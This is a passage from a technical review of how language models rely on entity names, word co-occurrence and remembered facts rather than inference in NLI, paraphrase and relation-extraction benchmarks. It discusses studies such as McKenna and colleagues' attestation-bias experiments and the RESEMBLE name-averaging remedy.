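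Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias. Gardner and colleagues model this bias by assuming that a data writer discards a share r of the examples that combine a word with an unexpected label. If the two labels would otherwise be equally common, the word has the expected label in 1/(2 − r) of its remaining examples. A name with 75% positive pairs corresponds to an r of two thirds. If r is only 0.1, the share is 52.6%, which the test with 28,000 words could detect only after about 9,000 examples. A larger dataset makes such a bias easier to detect, and perhaps easier for a model to learn.

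Running this test on MRPC's company names would show whether label counts explain the harm that frequency did not predict.

### Whether a trained model uses the clue

Even when the data contains a clue, a model may have learned something better, particularly if the clue covers few pairs. Gardner and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such clues on models by giving them a single word as input and leaving the other text empty. For a model trained on SNLI, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with each label with the 50 least associated. The strongly associated words raised the average probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on the much smaller RTE dataset, the rise for entailment was only 2.2 points. But one-word inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge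 that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested full sentences. They took SNLI pairs that a simple classifier could label correctly, usually from clues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the edited one puts her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that had learned only the clues in the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get nearly every edited pair wrong.

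A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI correctly labeled about 73% of the 300 edited pairs, compared with 91% of ordinary SNLI pairs, so it clearly used the premise. But it correctly labeled only 42% of the pairs that changed from neutral to entailment, so the title's "they don't" is too strong. The lower accuracy may come from the clues, the difficulty of the edited premises, or both.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random, which nearly always makes the correct answer "neutral". They then counted how often a model changed its answer on pairs it had first labelled entailment or contradiction. Fine-tuned models did so for 97% to 100% of these pairs on RTE but only 47% to 82% on MultiNLI, so on MultiNLI they often gave the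 same answer even when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. On PAWS, the share of changed answers was 79% to 100%.

The strength of the clue did not reliably predict whether models used it. Models trained on reading comprehension data with very strong clues in one text alone still changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Elazar and colleagues also point out that a model can pass their test by relying on word overlap, since two random texts share few words. A score near 100% therefore rules out reliance on one text alone, but not reliance on overlap.

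Prompted models can also be insensitive to changes in their input. A 2022 version of GPT-3 changed its answer for 92.9% of MultiNLI pairs when the prompt only described the task, but for 62.0% when the prompt included nine solved examples, although its ordinary accuracy rose with the examples. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI's labels. Memorisation could explain a low score, but it explains the effect of the examples only if they helped the model recognise the dataset.

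The same two steps apply to names. The z-statistic finds names with lopsided labels, and a swap test then shows whether they affect the model's predictions. For example, a name that occurs mostly in non-paraphrases can replace a name of the same type and frequency that has balanced labels. If predictions shift towards "different", the model probably uses the name as a clue.

### Word pairs seen in training

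An early test of one-word replacements found a strong link between a model's accuracy and its training data. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word to make each hypothesis. For example, a man holding a saxophone in the premise might hold an electric guitar in the hypothesis. Most of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. The pairs that change a country, nationality or planet closely resemble one-sided name swaps.

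All the replacement words occur in SNLI, and people find the pairs easy, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1%. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI's own test set to 65.6%. DecAtt's fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. For a third model, which converts each sentence into numbers separately before comparing them, the fall was from 86.0% to 62.2%. Their accuracy on contradictions varied widely with the kind of word:

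| Replaced word | DecAtt | ESIM | Separate-sentence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Musical instruments | 96.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| Nationalities | 37.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% |
| Countries | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Planets | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% |

Captions often mention colours and rarely mention planets, so the models had more chances to learn that red and blue exclude each other. To check this for ESIM, Glockner and colleagues counted, for each word pair, the training contradictions with the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. Accuracy was 40.2% for pairs with no such examples, 70.6% for those with one to four, and 98.5% for those with 100 or more. ESIM had apparently learned many exclusions separately for each word pair.

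The way a model compares sentences matters as well as the training counts, since the separate-sentence model learned from the same data and did far better on countries and nationalities. DecAtt and ESIM compare sentences word by word, which makes it hard for them to tell "Mexico" from "Peru", as it did with first names. DecAtt's accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% for moderately similar words to 20.2% for the most similar ones.

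Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, found that even the order in which two opposites appear can affect a model's prediction. They took SNLI contradictions with opposites such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words, which leaves the pair a contradiction. The ESIM model classified 93.3% of the swapped pairs correctly overall, but only 60.0% of those where the new order had never occurred in training. It had not fully learned that opposites exclude each other in either order.

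The results for general and specific terms fit less neatly. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" can turn an entailment into a neutral pair, and ESIM was right on only 31.5% of the pairs whose label changed in this way. But it did no worse than average on pairs where the two words had mostly occurred under a different label in training. Its main problem with these swaps was that it tended to keep its original answer.

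All these models are older than BERT and learned about word relations mostly from SNLI. Models with more pretraining have many other ways to learn that Mexico is not Peru, so the exact figures do not apply to them, but the method still does. For any fine-tuned model, a tester can count how often the two names in a one-sided swap occur together under each label and check whether accuracy rises with the count.

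### What names carry from pretraining

Some of what a pretrained model associates with a name comes from the form of the name itself. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, examined fill-in-the-blank questions that other researchers had used to measure BERT's factual knowledge. They argued that BERT sometimes guesses from how a name looks, for example that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. When they removed the facts that were easy to guess this way, BERT's precision fell sharply.

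Swapping one name for another of the same type can therefore change what a model infers about a person, even if the model has no information about anyone with either name. Replacing an Italian-sounding name with a Korean-sounding one in a text about someone's first language could change the answer. Using an invented name would not prevent this if the name still looked Italian.

A first name alone can also bring in associations with a famous person who has it, even when the text is clearly about someone else. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *"You are grounded!"*, studied given names in several pretrained language models. After "Donald", a model may predict "Trump" as the next word. The texts that models generated from "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names and were often more negative. Swapping names in reading comprehension questions sometimes changed the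 models' answers.

Models also tend to split rarer names into more tokens, and both rarity and token length vary with the race, ethnicity and gender that people associate with a name. An and Rudinger (2023) separated these factors in *Nichelle and Nancy* by replacing first names in questions about everyday social situations and comparing names that differed in one factor while controlling for the others. Both the demographic associations and the number of tokens affected the models' behaviour.

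If Vietnamese names cause more errors than American ones, a tester cannot conclude that the model associates anything with Vietnamese people unless the names compared have similar frequency and token length. But using only single-token names to avoid tokenisation problems will leave out most names from some groups, along with any errors those names cause.

### When two names predict the relation between them

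Relation extraction is the task where names could most obviously act as a shortcut. The model reads a sentence with two marked entities and identifies the relation stated between them, such as a person's employer or an organisation's founder. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" and the false sentence "Barack Obama painted the Mona Lisa" both state that the person created the painting.

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, examined TACRED, a widely used dataset with 42 relation labels. They hid everything except the two names and found that LUKE, a language model with special representations for entities, still predicted the correct label for over 70% of the test items. However, about 80% of TACRED's items have the label "no relation", so if the 70% figure covers all test items, a program that always gave that answer would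 score higher. The small number of names is better evidence of a risk of shortcuts. Only 420 different names serve as the first entity in the 15,509 test items, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the first entity in 270 of those items.

The researchers then replaced the names of people and organisations with random names of the same type from Wikipedia. Whenever a model still gave the right answer, they tried another name, up to 200 times. F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0 for LUKE and from 74.6 to 49.3 for a second model, IRE. These are worst-case scores, like the worst of 50 company names in the paraphrase experiment.

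Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, drew one random replacement for each entity. Their headline figure is an average loss of 48.5% in F1, but this includes tests that hide the names or replace a person with, for instance, a company. The tests that keep the type are more relevant here. In one of them, the new names come from other sentences that state the same relation. In the other, they come from sentences that state a different one. The F1 scores when both names change were:

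| Model | Original names | New names from the same relation | New names from a different relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.0 | 64.9 | 57.3 |
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 39.8 | 35.1 |
| Average of all models tested | 68.0 | 48.1 | 39.2 |

Both tests remove the original combination of names, which lowers the average by about 20 points. Names from a different relation lower it by another nine. We would expect this further loss if models associate individual names with particular relations. But names from the same relation may also fit the sentence better, as Michelangelo fits a sentence about painting better than Obama does, so the nine points are probably an upper estimate of the effect of that association.

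Wang and colleagues also trained a version of IRE that saw only the entities' types in place of their names. It scored 60.9 on TACRED, about 14 points below the normal version, which gives an idea of how much the names contribute to an ordinary score. On the swapped items, where the names no longer matched the relations and did harm, it scored 61.3, 12 points above the normal version.

These losses are much larger than those in paraphrase detection, where random company names did not lower BERT's average score. The tasks differ in how well the names alone predict the answer. A pair of names such as "Leonardo da Vinci" and "Mona Lisa" strongly suggests one relation, whereas the same company name in two news sentences suggests little about whether the sentences match. NLI can resemble either case. If the hypothesis is "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", the two names alone make it look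 true, even when the premise says only that he owned the painting.

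## Separating remembered facts and word statistics from inference

A model that already takes the hypothesis to be true can answer "entailed" without using the premise. McKenna and colleagues tested how often large language models do this. They prompted the models instead of fine-tuning them on labelled pairs, which makes annotation artifacts a less likely cause of any errors. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this tendency, called attestation bias, has effects similar to those of annotation artifacts but comes from pretraining.

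### Five versions of each pair

The experiments use the Levy/Holt dataset. In each pair, the premise and hypothesis have the same two entities and one predicate each, such as "exports", so whether the hypothesis follows depends only on the predicates. McKenna and colleagues used the directional part of the dataset, where entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but the reverse is not true. A model can't solve such pairs just by measuring how similar the predicates are in meaning. The test set has 1,784 pairs, half of them entailments.

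To find out whether a model already treated a hypothesis as true, the researchers gave it the hypothesis alone and asked for "true", "unknown" or "false". The prompt included three solved examples: Google bought YouTube (true), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees (unknown), and the sun rises from the west (false). They call a hypothesis attested if the model answers "true". This label is based only on the model's answer, not on a search of its training text, although the word "attested" suggests that the statement occurs there.

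They then altered the pairs in four ways. In the table, "India imports rice" is an invented example, and the other sentences come from McKenna and colleagues.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | India exports rice | entailed |
| Random premise | India imports rice | India exports rice | not entailed |
| Placeholders | location X exports tons of food Y | location X exports food Y | entailed |
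| Rare real names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies | entailed |
| Frequent real names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | Helsinki exports Granny Smith | entailed |

The random-premise version replaces the premise's predicate with one from elsewhere in the dataset. This doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, but the premise usually no longer supports it. The other three versions change only the names.

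The models were Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Google's PaLM-540B. Each prompt contained four solved examples with explanations, because the models did poorly without them. The models chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the researchers counted the last two as "not entailed". LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, while OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions. A bias that all three share therefore probably comes from pretraining.

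### Wrong answers after a random premise

Among random-premise pairs, GPT-3.5 predicted "entailed" for 41.3% of those whose hypothesis it had labeled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM.

Some of these answers were right, because 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. These pairs could inflate the ratio if most of them had attested hypotheses, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. As an extreme case, suppose that all of these pairs had attested hypotheses, that half of all hypotheses were attested, and that GPT-3.5 accepted every true entailment. It would still have accepted about 27% of the remaining pairs with attested hypotheses, well above 18.8%.

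A bigger problem is that attested hypotheses may differ from the others in more than their truth. A vague claim, such as that a country has rice, is more likely to be true than a specific one, and may also seem to follow from almost any premise about the same country and food. McKenna and colleagues compared different hypotheses, not true and false versions of the same claim, so their ratios show that the errors are associated with attestation but don't prove that attestation caused them.

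The researchers also told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should ignore whether they were true. It then wrongly accepted 39.0% of pairs with attested hypotheses and 17.6% of the others. Both rates were slightly lower than before, but the first was still 2.2 times the second.

### How much of the loss is a shift towards "no"

Changing the names made the models miss many entailments. GPT-3.5's recall, the share of true entailments it accepted, fell from 92.3% with the original names to 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with frequent ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models use names as an index to look up what they have memorised, so changing a name prevents the lookup.

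Precision, the share of a model's "entailed" answers that are right, barely fell for any model and rose for GPT-3.5, from 62.4% to 68.8% with frequent names. Because half of the pairs are entailments, precision and recall together determine how often each model wrongly accepted a pair, and its overall accuracy:

| Model | Names | True entailments accepted | Other pairs wrongly accepted | Accuracy |
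|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Original | 68.4% | 34% | 67% |
| | Placeholders | 66.9% | 30% | 68% |
| | Rare | 63.8% | 36% | 64% |
| | Frequent | 53.7% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 92.3% | 56% | 68% |
| | Placeholders | 75.7% | 41% | 68% |
| | Rare | 66.5% | 35% | 66% |
| | Frequent | 55.3% | 25% | 65% |
| PaLM | Original | 76.2% | 28% | 74% |
| | Placeholders | 50.8% | 13% | 69% |
| | Rare | 58.7% | 26% | 66% |
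| | Frequent | 52.4% | 22% | 65% |

With frequent names, GPT-3.5's recall fell by 37 points, but its accuracy fell by only about three. It accepted fewer of both the entailed and the non-entailed pairs, so most of the fall in recall was a general shift towards answering "no". PaLM's accuracy fell by about eight points, so it also became worse at distinguishing entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

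Accuracy still depends on where a model draws the line between "entailed" and "not entailed". To avoid this, McKenna and colleagues also used a score based on how confident a model is that each pair is an entailment. Lowering the confidence required for an "entailed" answer raises recall and usually lowers precision, which traces out a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) summarises how well the model ranks entailments above other pairs. Random ranking gives an area equal to p, the share of entailments in the data, so the researchers rescale the area:

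normalised AUC = (AUC − p) / (1 − p)

The result is 0 for random ranking and 100% for perfect ranking. If half of the pairs are entailments, an area of 65% becomes 15/50, or 30%. The normalised scores on the 630 pairs of the development set, which the researchers used to choose their prompts, were:

| Names | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0 | 49.2 | 60.9 |
| Placeholders | 34.6 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
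| Rare | 31.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Frequent | 26.3 | 34.2 | 35.3 |

Rare names barely changed LLaMA's score, so its lower recall with them does not necessarily mean that it could no longer recognise entailments. Rare names lowered GPT-3.5's score by about six points and PaLM's by 17. Frequent names lowered all three models' scores, which a shift in the threshold cannot explain. All these scores are somewhat inflated because each is for the best of four prompt wordings.

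McKenna and colleagues infer that models are worse at drawing new conclusions about entities that appear more often in their training data. This may be because statements about frequent names conflict more often with what the model has memorized. For example, the training data may contain enough about Helsinki for a model to treat "Helsinki exports apples" as unlikely, but it probably contains nothing about what Sloterdijk exports.

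The team repeated the test on RTE-1, which has longer and more varied sentences. GPT-3.5's recall fell less than on Levy/Holt, from 96.5% to 80.5% with frequent names. PaLM's fell by only two points, and LLaMA's rose from 52.5% to 60.5% with rare names. Recall is again misleading, though, because LLaMA also accepted more wrong pairs and its accuracy fell by about two points. GPT-3.5 lost about five points of accuracy with frequent names, slightly more than on Levy/Holt. Placeholders lowered PaLM's recall by 12.5 points, far more than real names did, so the unnatural wording may have been the main problem. RTE-1 is also a less reliable test of name swaps, because some of its pairs may depend on facts about particular entities.

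### Rare and common predicates

Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment often goes from the specific to the general. For example, sprinting entails running, and "sprint" is the rarer verb. A model could therefore do well by answering "entailed" whenever the premise's predicate is rarer than the hypothesis's, without comparing their meanings. McKenna and colleagues call this tendency relative frequency bias. They estimated each predicate's frequency from Google's counts of phrases in books between 1950 and 2019, and set aside the third of pairs whose predicates were about equally common.

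On Levy/Holt, this rule is right for 972 of the remaining 1,192 pairs, or 82%. If it guessed randomly on the pairs set aside, it would be right for about 71% of the whole test set. The three models scored between 67% and 74% with the original names, so a program that only counts phrases would do about as well. This is a serious flaw in the benchmark, because an ordinary score doesn't show whether a model used inference or phrase counts. On RTE-1, the rule is right for only 286 of 533 pairs, or 54%.

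To test whether models follow the rule, the researchers used random premises and replaced the names with placeholders. This left almost no attested hypotheses, with GPT-3.5 calling only two of the placeholder versions true. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM wrongly answered "entailed" 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, when the premise's predicate was the rarer one. The difference was smaller with the original names, perhaps because the models relied more on memory when they could.

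Random premises that truly entail the hypothesis are a greater concern here than for attestation bias, because a rare, specific predicate is more likely than a common one to entail it by chance. Part of the 1.6 to 2.0 may therefore be correct inference, and only checking the labels in each group could show how much.

### Scores when a shortcut gives the wrong answer

McKenna and colleagues then divided the ordinary pairs by whether each bias would lead to the right answer. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". Because the hypothesis is also well known, attestation bias gives the right answer, and they call such pairs consistent with the bias. The reversed pair is adversarial because its hypothesis, "Google bought YouTube", is still true and well known but doesn't follow from the premise, since owning a company does not require having bought it.

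The table gives normalised AUC on Levy/Holt for both kinds of pair.

| Model and names | Attestation: consistent | Attestation: adversarial | Frequency: consistent | Frequency: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM, original | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA, placeholders | 52.1 | 34.4 | 55.3 | 34.9 |
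| GPT-3.5, placeholders | 67.1 | 18.8 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| PaLM, placeholders | 58.1 | 46.6 | 59.9 | 47.3 |

With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were only slightly better than random when attestation pointed to the wrong answer. The gaps were similarly large when a majority vote of the three models determined what counted as attested, so they do not come from one model's unusual response to the prompt.

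Based on the placeholder rows, remembered statements appear to explain only part of these gaps. GPT-3.5 still scored 48 points lower on the adversarial pairs, about two thirds of its original gap, when it could no longer recall facts about the entities. The two groups of pairs must therefore differ in another way, such as their predicates. Placeholders removed more of the gap for the other two models, leaving 18 points for LLaMA and 12 for PaLM. If the remaining gap measures how the groups differ in difficulty, names account for about 40 points of the original gap for LLaMA, 26 for GPT-3.5 and 36 for PaLM.

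The adversarial scores also give some idea of how much inference remains. A model that followed only the bias would rank these pairs the wrong way round and score below zero. The models scored between 35 and 47 with the names hidden and predicate frequency pointing to the wrong answer, so they must have used other information about the predicates. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that this could be real inference or another, unidentified bias.

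They also ran a smaller test of GPT-4 without solved examples, using the majority vote to group the pairs. Its F1 was 85.1 on consistent pairs and 67.6 on adversarial ones. Answering "entailed" every time would score 70.3 and 62.0, so GPT-4 beat that strategy by about 15 points on consistent pairs and about six on adversarial ones.

### Remembered facts and familiar pairs of names

A model might call "India exports rice" true because it has learned this fact, or only because "India" and "rice" often appear together. Replacing the two words at random removes both the fact and the familiar pairing, so the drop in recall can't show which one the model had been using. The attestation question can't show this either.

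Remembered facts and word statistics are hard to separate because words that often appear together are often linked by a fact. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often words appear in the same document in the Pile, the text collection used to train the open model GPT-J. They then had models complete factual statements, such as one about the capital of Canada. A program that chose the candidate answer appearing most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, did no better when limited to the same candidates.

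Word co-occurrence can mislead a model when the subject appears more often with a wrong answer than with the correct one. Bell Labs belongs to Nokia, but GPT-J named Google as its owner. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the subject appeared more often with the model's answer than with the correct one. This share rises from 0% to 95% as the correct answer appears with the subject less often. But the trend is partly automatic, because no word can appear with the subject more often than the most frequent one, while almost any word can appear more often than a very rare one.

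Kang and Choi found that larger models, including GPT-4, were also less accurate on facts whose two parts rarely appear together. They used the Pile as a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which is not public.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to show that such counts cause a model's answers. They compared the two terms that appear most often with each subject, such as Apple and then Google for the browser Safari. The models completed sentences about the real relation, such as which company makes Safari, and about a different one, such as which company bought it. A model that relies only on how often the terms appear together would answer "Apple" to both.

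Appearing with the subject more often than any other name raised a name's chance of being BERT's answer by 18.5 percentage points. Training on the exact statement, rather than on the same fact in other words, raised the chance of a correct answer by only 3.0 points. Across 25 versions of BERT, the effect of pairing averaged almost zero for occupations and 58 points for capitals. For a RoBERTa model that the team trained itself, the overall effect was 5.8 points. These estimates depend on the team having accounted for everything else that affects both the counts and the answers. They suggest that BERT relied more on pairings than on memorised sentences, but they do not measure memory of facts that appeared in the training text in several different wordings.

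A model can also learn a pairing without learning the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented countries and cities and trained models on statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The smaller LLaMA 3 model then answered every simple question correctly, but only 58% of multiple-choice questions and 39% of questions that required combining two facts. Another test compares the probability of an answer after a statement and after its negation:

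negation ratio = P(Copperton | the capital city of Andoria is) / P(Copperton | the capital city of Andoria is not)

A model that has learned the fact should give Copperton a much higher probability after "is" than after "is not". Models trained on the direct statements gave Copperton about the same probability after both, though much higher than they gave other cities.

Difficulty with negation does not fully explain this result, because other copies of the models learned the same facts from different passages and had clearly higher negation ratios. Those passages mentioned several cities and identified the capital only indirectly, for example by its colour. The LLaMA 3 copy trained on them answered 99% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 93% of those that combined two facts. A few invented facts may not be representative of what models learn in pretraining, where each fact appears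 in many more forms. But the method could improve the attestation question. If a model labels both "India exports rice" and "India does not export rice" as true, it has probably learned only the pairing of India and rice.

The "facts" a model remembers can also be false. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained very small models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names consistently swapped, so that France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Given the true and swapped versions of new paragraphs, the models preferred the true one 46% to 49% of the time, so for such models at least, a consistent falsehood is as easy to learn as a fact.

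### A test that would tell facts from pairings

The Bell Labs example suggests how to separate the two explanations. A tester could use the premise "Nokia hired an engineer from Bell Labs" with the hypothesis "Nokia owns Bell Labs", then change "Nokia" to "Google" in both sentences. The hypothesis does not follow from the premise in either version. In the Nokia version it is true but less familiar, and in the Google version it is false but more familiar. The predicates stay the same, so their relative frequency cannot explain a difference in the model's answers.

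The table shows how each explanation would affect a model's answers in this test and in McKenna and colleagues' experiments.

| What drives the answers | Random premise, true hypothesis | Placeholders or random names, valid premise | "Nokia owns Bell Labs", no support | "Google owns Bell Labs", no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | not entailed | entailed | not entailed | not entailed |
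| Remembered facts | too many "entailed" | too few "entailed" | too many "entailed" | no increase |
| Familiar pairings | too many "entailed" | too few "entailed" | some increase in "entailed" | larger increase in "entailed" |
| Predicate frequency | too many "entailed" if the premise's predicate is rarer | no change from the original names | same as for Google | same as for Nokia |
| Faulty test items | "entailed" is sometimes right | "not entailed" is sometimes right | unlikely if people check the items | unlikely if people check the items |

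Relying on remembered facts and relying on familiar word pairings should produce the same errors in the two existing experiments but different errors in the new test. A full experiment would need many such sets, each with a third name that makes the hypothesis false and unfamiliar. For Bell Labs, the third name could be a company rarely mentioned with it. Wrong "entailed" answers for that company would be a baseline for the other two names.

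The tester should also give the model each hypothesis alone, and keep only sets where the model labels the true claim true and both false ones false. GPT-J gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs, so for that model the false claim might act as a remembered fact, and this example would not separate the explanations. It would also be best to start with models whose training text is public, so that the tester can count the pairings directly.

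Another check would be to include premises that support the hypothesis. "Google is the sole owner of Bell Labs" is false, but it entails "Google owns Bell Labs". A model that relied on remembered facts would tend to reject this pair, while one that relied on familiar pairings would tend to accept it. Such pairs would also reveal a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no", which made the recall figures hard to interpret.

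### Believable conclusions and newer models

Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. For example, people may accept that "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water" together prove that roses are flowers, although they don't. This tendency is a content effect, meaning that an argument's subject matter changes how well people judge its logic. Language models show content effects too, and researchers have tested for them in newer models than those McKenna and colleagues studied.

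*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several models, including GPT-3.5, Chinchilla and versions of PaLM 2. On syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises, people and all the models were significantly more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. A simple NLI task gave a premise such as "puddles are bigger than seas" and asked whether seas were therefore bigger or smaller than puddles. On this task, the effect on accuracy was not significant for people or any of the models.

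Beliefs may affect answers mainly when the inference itself is difficult, which could explain why this result differs from the strong attestation bias on Levy/Holt. Levy/Holt was hard for the models, whereas both people and models got most of the puddle questions right, which left little room for beliefs to cause errors. Even on the puddle questions, the models were less confident when the right answer was unbelievable.

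Models that reason step by step still show the effect on harder problems. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six datasets, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. They told the models to use only the premises. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with what the models had learned in training and 58% when it conflicted. On the team's own dataset, adding steps to an argument did not widen the gap much, but the gap varied with the argument's logical form. It was small for "if A then B; A; therefore B" and over 30 points for some forms that involve negation. Asking the models first whether the conclusion was believable halved the average gap to seven points. This worked better than McKenna and colleagues' instruction to ignore the truth, though the two were tested on different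 models and tasks.

Political content can have a similar effect. In *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) wrote logically equivalent inferences whose conclusions favoured the left or the right. They found unreliable answers and widespread political bias across 16 model configurations. For the English examples, the bias persisted in every setting they tried.

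On simple syllogisms, the best models from 2025 make almost no errors of this kind. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured how much more accurate each model was when logic and belief agreed than when the two pointed to different answers. The difference was 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 28.0 for a Qwen3 model designed to reason at length and 46.9 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

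The large differences come mostly from how the researchers divided the problems. They counted conclusions with made-up words as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore appear to have a belief bias of 52 points, even though it ignored the content.

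The Qwen3 model accepted only 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. If it had made these errors regardless of believability, it would still have shown a bias of about 30 points, slightly more than was measured. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, and the same calculation accounts for about 43 points of its 47-point bias. Most of the apparent belief bias in these two models was therefore a tendency to answer "invalid", much like GPT-3.5's shift towards "no" after a name swap. This problem does not affect the results for the Gemini models and GPT-OSS-20B, because they judged over 99% of the arguments correctly.

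A shared research task in 2026, SemEval-2026 Task 11, made resistance to content effects part of the score. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, in which CE is the size of the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A system keeps its full accuracy only if believability has no effect on its answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes how some teams used a language model to translate each argument into logical notation and a theorem prover to check its validity. The prover works only with the formulas, so believability can affect the result only through errors in translation.

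Research suggests that language models have mechanisms for inference but cannot fully isolate them from what they have learned about the world. Both SemEval papers cite a 2025 study by Kim, Valentino and Freitas, who traced how language models process syllogisms. They found a mechanism that works independently of content, but other parts of the network that carry beliefs about the world interfere with it.

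The evidence on content effects is more recent than the evidence on names. McKenna and colleagues ran their full set of name swaps only on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are now several generations old. The studies of newer models mostly test formal arguments, where the logical form determines the answer, so they do not show whether a current model is still more likely to accept "Google owns YouTube" than an equally unsupported claim about two companies absent from its training data.

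## Making predictions depend less on names

Some remedies for name sensitivity change only the model's input at test time, while others need further training or a new kind of model. Most published results measure whether a remedy makes answers more consistent when a name changes in both texts, but few measure whether the model still responds to a name that affects the correct answer.

### Averaging over a few familiar names

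*What's in a Name?* presents RESEMBLE, a remedy that works with any trained model. A tagger finds the company names in a pair of sentences. RESEMBLE then makes copies of the pair with familiar names in their place, runs the model on every version and combines the predictions. The team chose these familiar names, which they call canonical, from names on which the model does well. For paraphrases, they used Microsoft, Nasdaq and IBM, or Microsoft alone.

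For each possible label y, RESEMBLE calculates:

score(y) = (1 − c) × P(y | original) + c × [P(y | original) × P(y | copy 1) × … × P(y | copy M)]^(1/(M+1))

Here c is the tagger's confidence that it has marked the names correctly, and M is the number of canonical names. The part in square brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the predictions for all the versions. When c is low, the copies may be faulty, so the formula gives more weight to the original. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1.

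Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the team first flattens the prediction for the original pair by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. Suppose a model gives a pair with an unusual company name a probability of 0.9 for "different" and 0.1 for "same". Flattening turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. When "Microsoft" replaces the unusual name, the model gives 0.1 for "different" and 0.9 for "same". The geometric means are √(0.75 × 0.1), or 0.27, for "different" and √(0.25 × 0.9), or 0.47, for "same". If c is 0.9, the scores are 0.32 and 0.45, so the answer changes to "same", with a probability of 0.58. If c is 0.5, the scores are 0.51 and 0.36, and the answer stays "different".

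The F1 scores on the 218 paraphrase pairs that name a company were:

| Names in the pairs | BERT alone | With Microsoft | With all three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Random names, mean of ten copies | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Worst of 50 names for each pair | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
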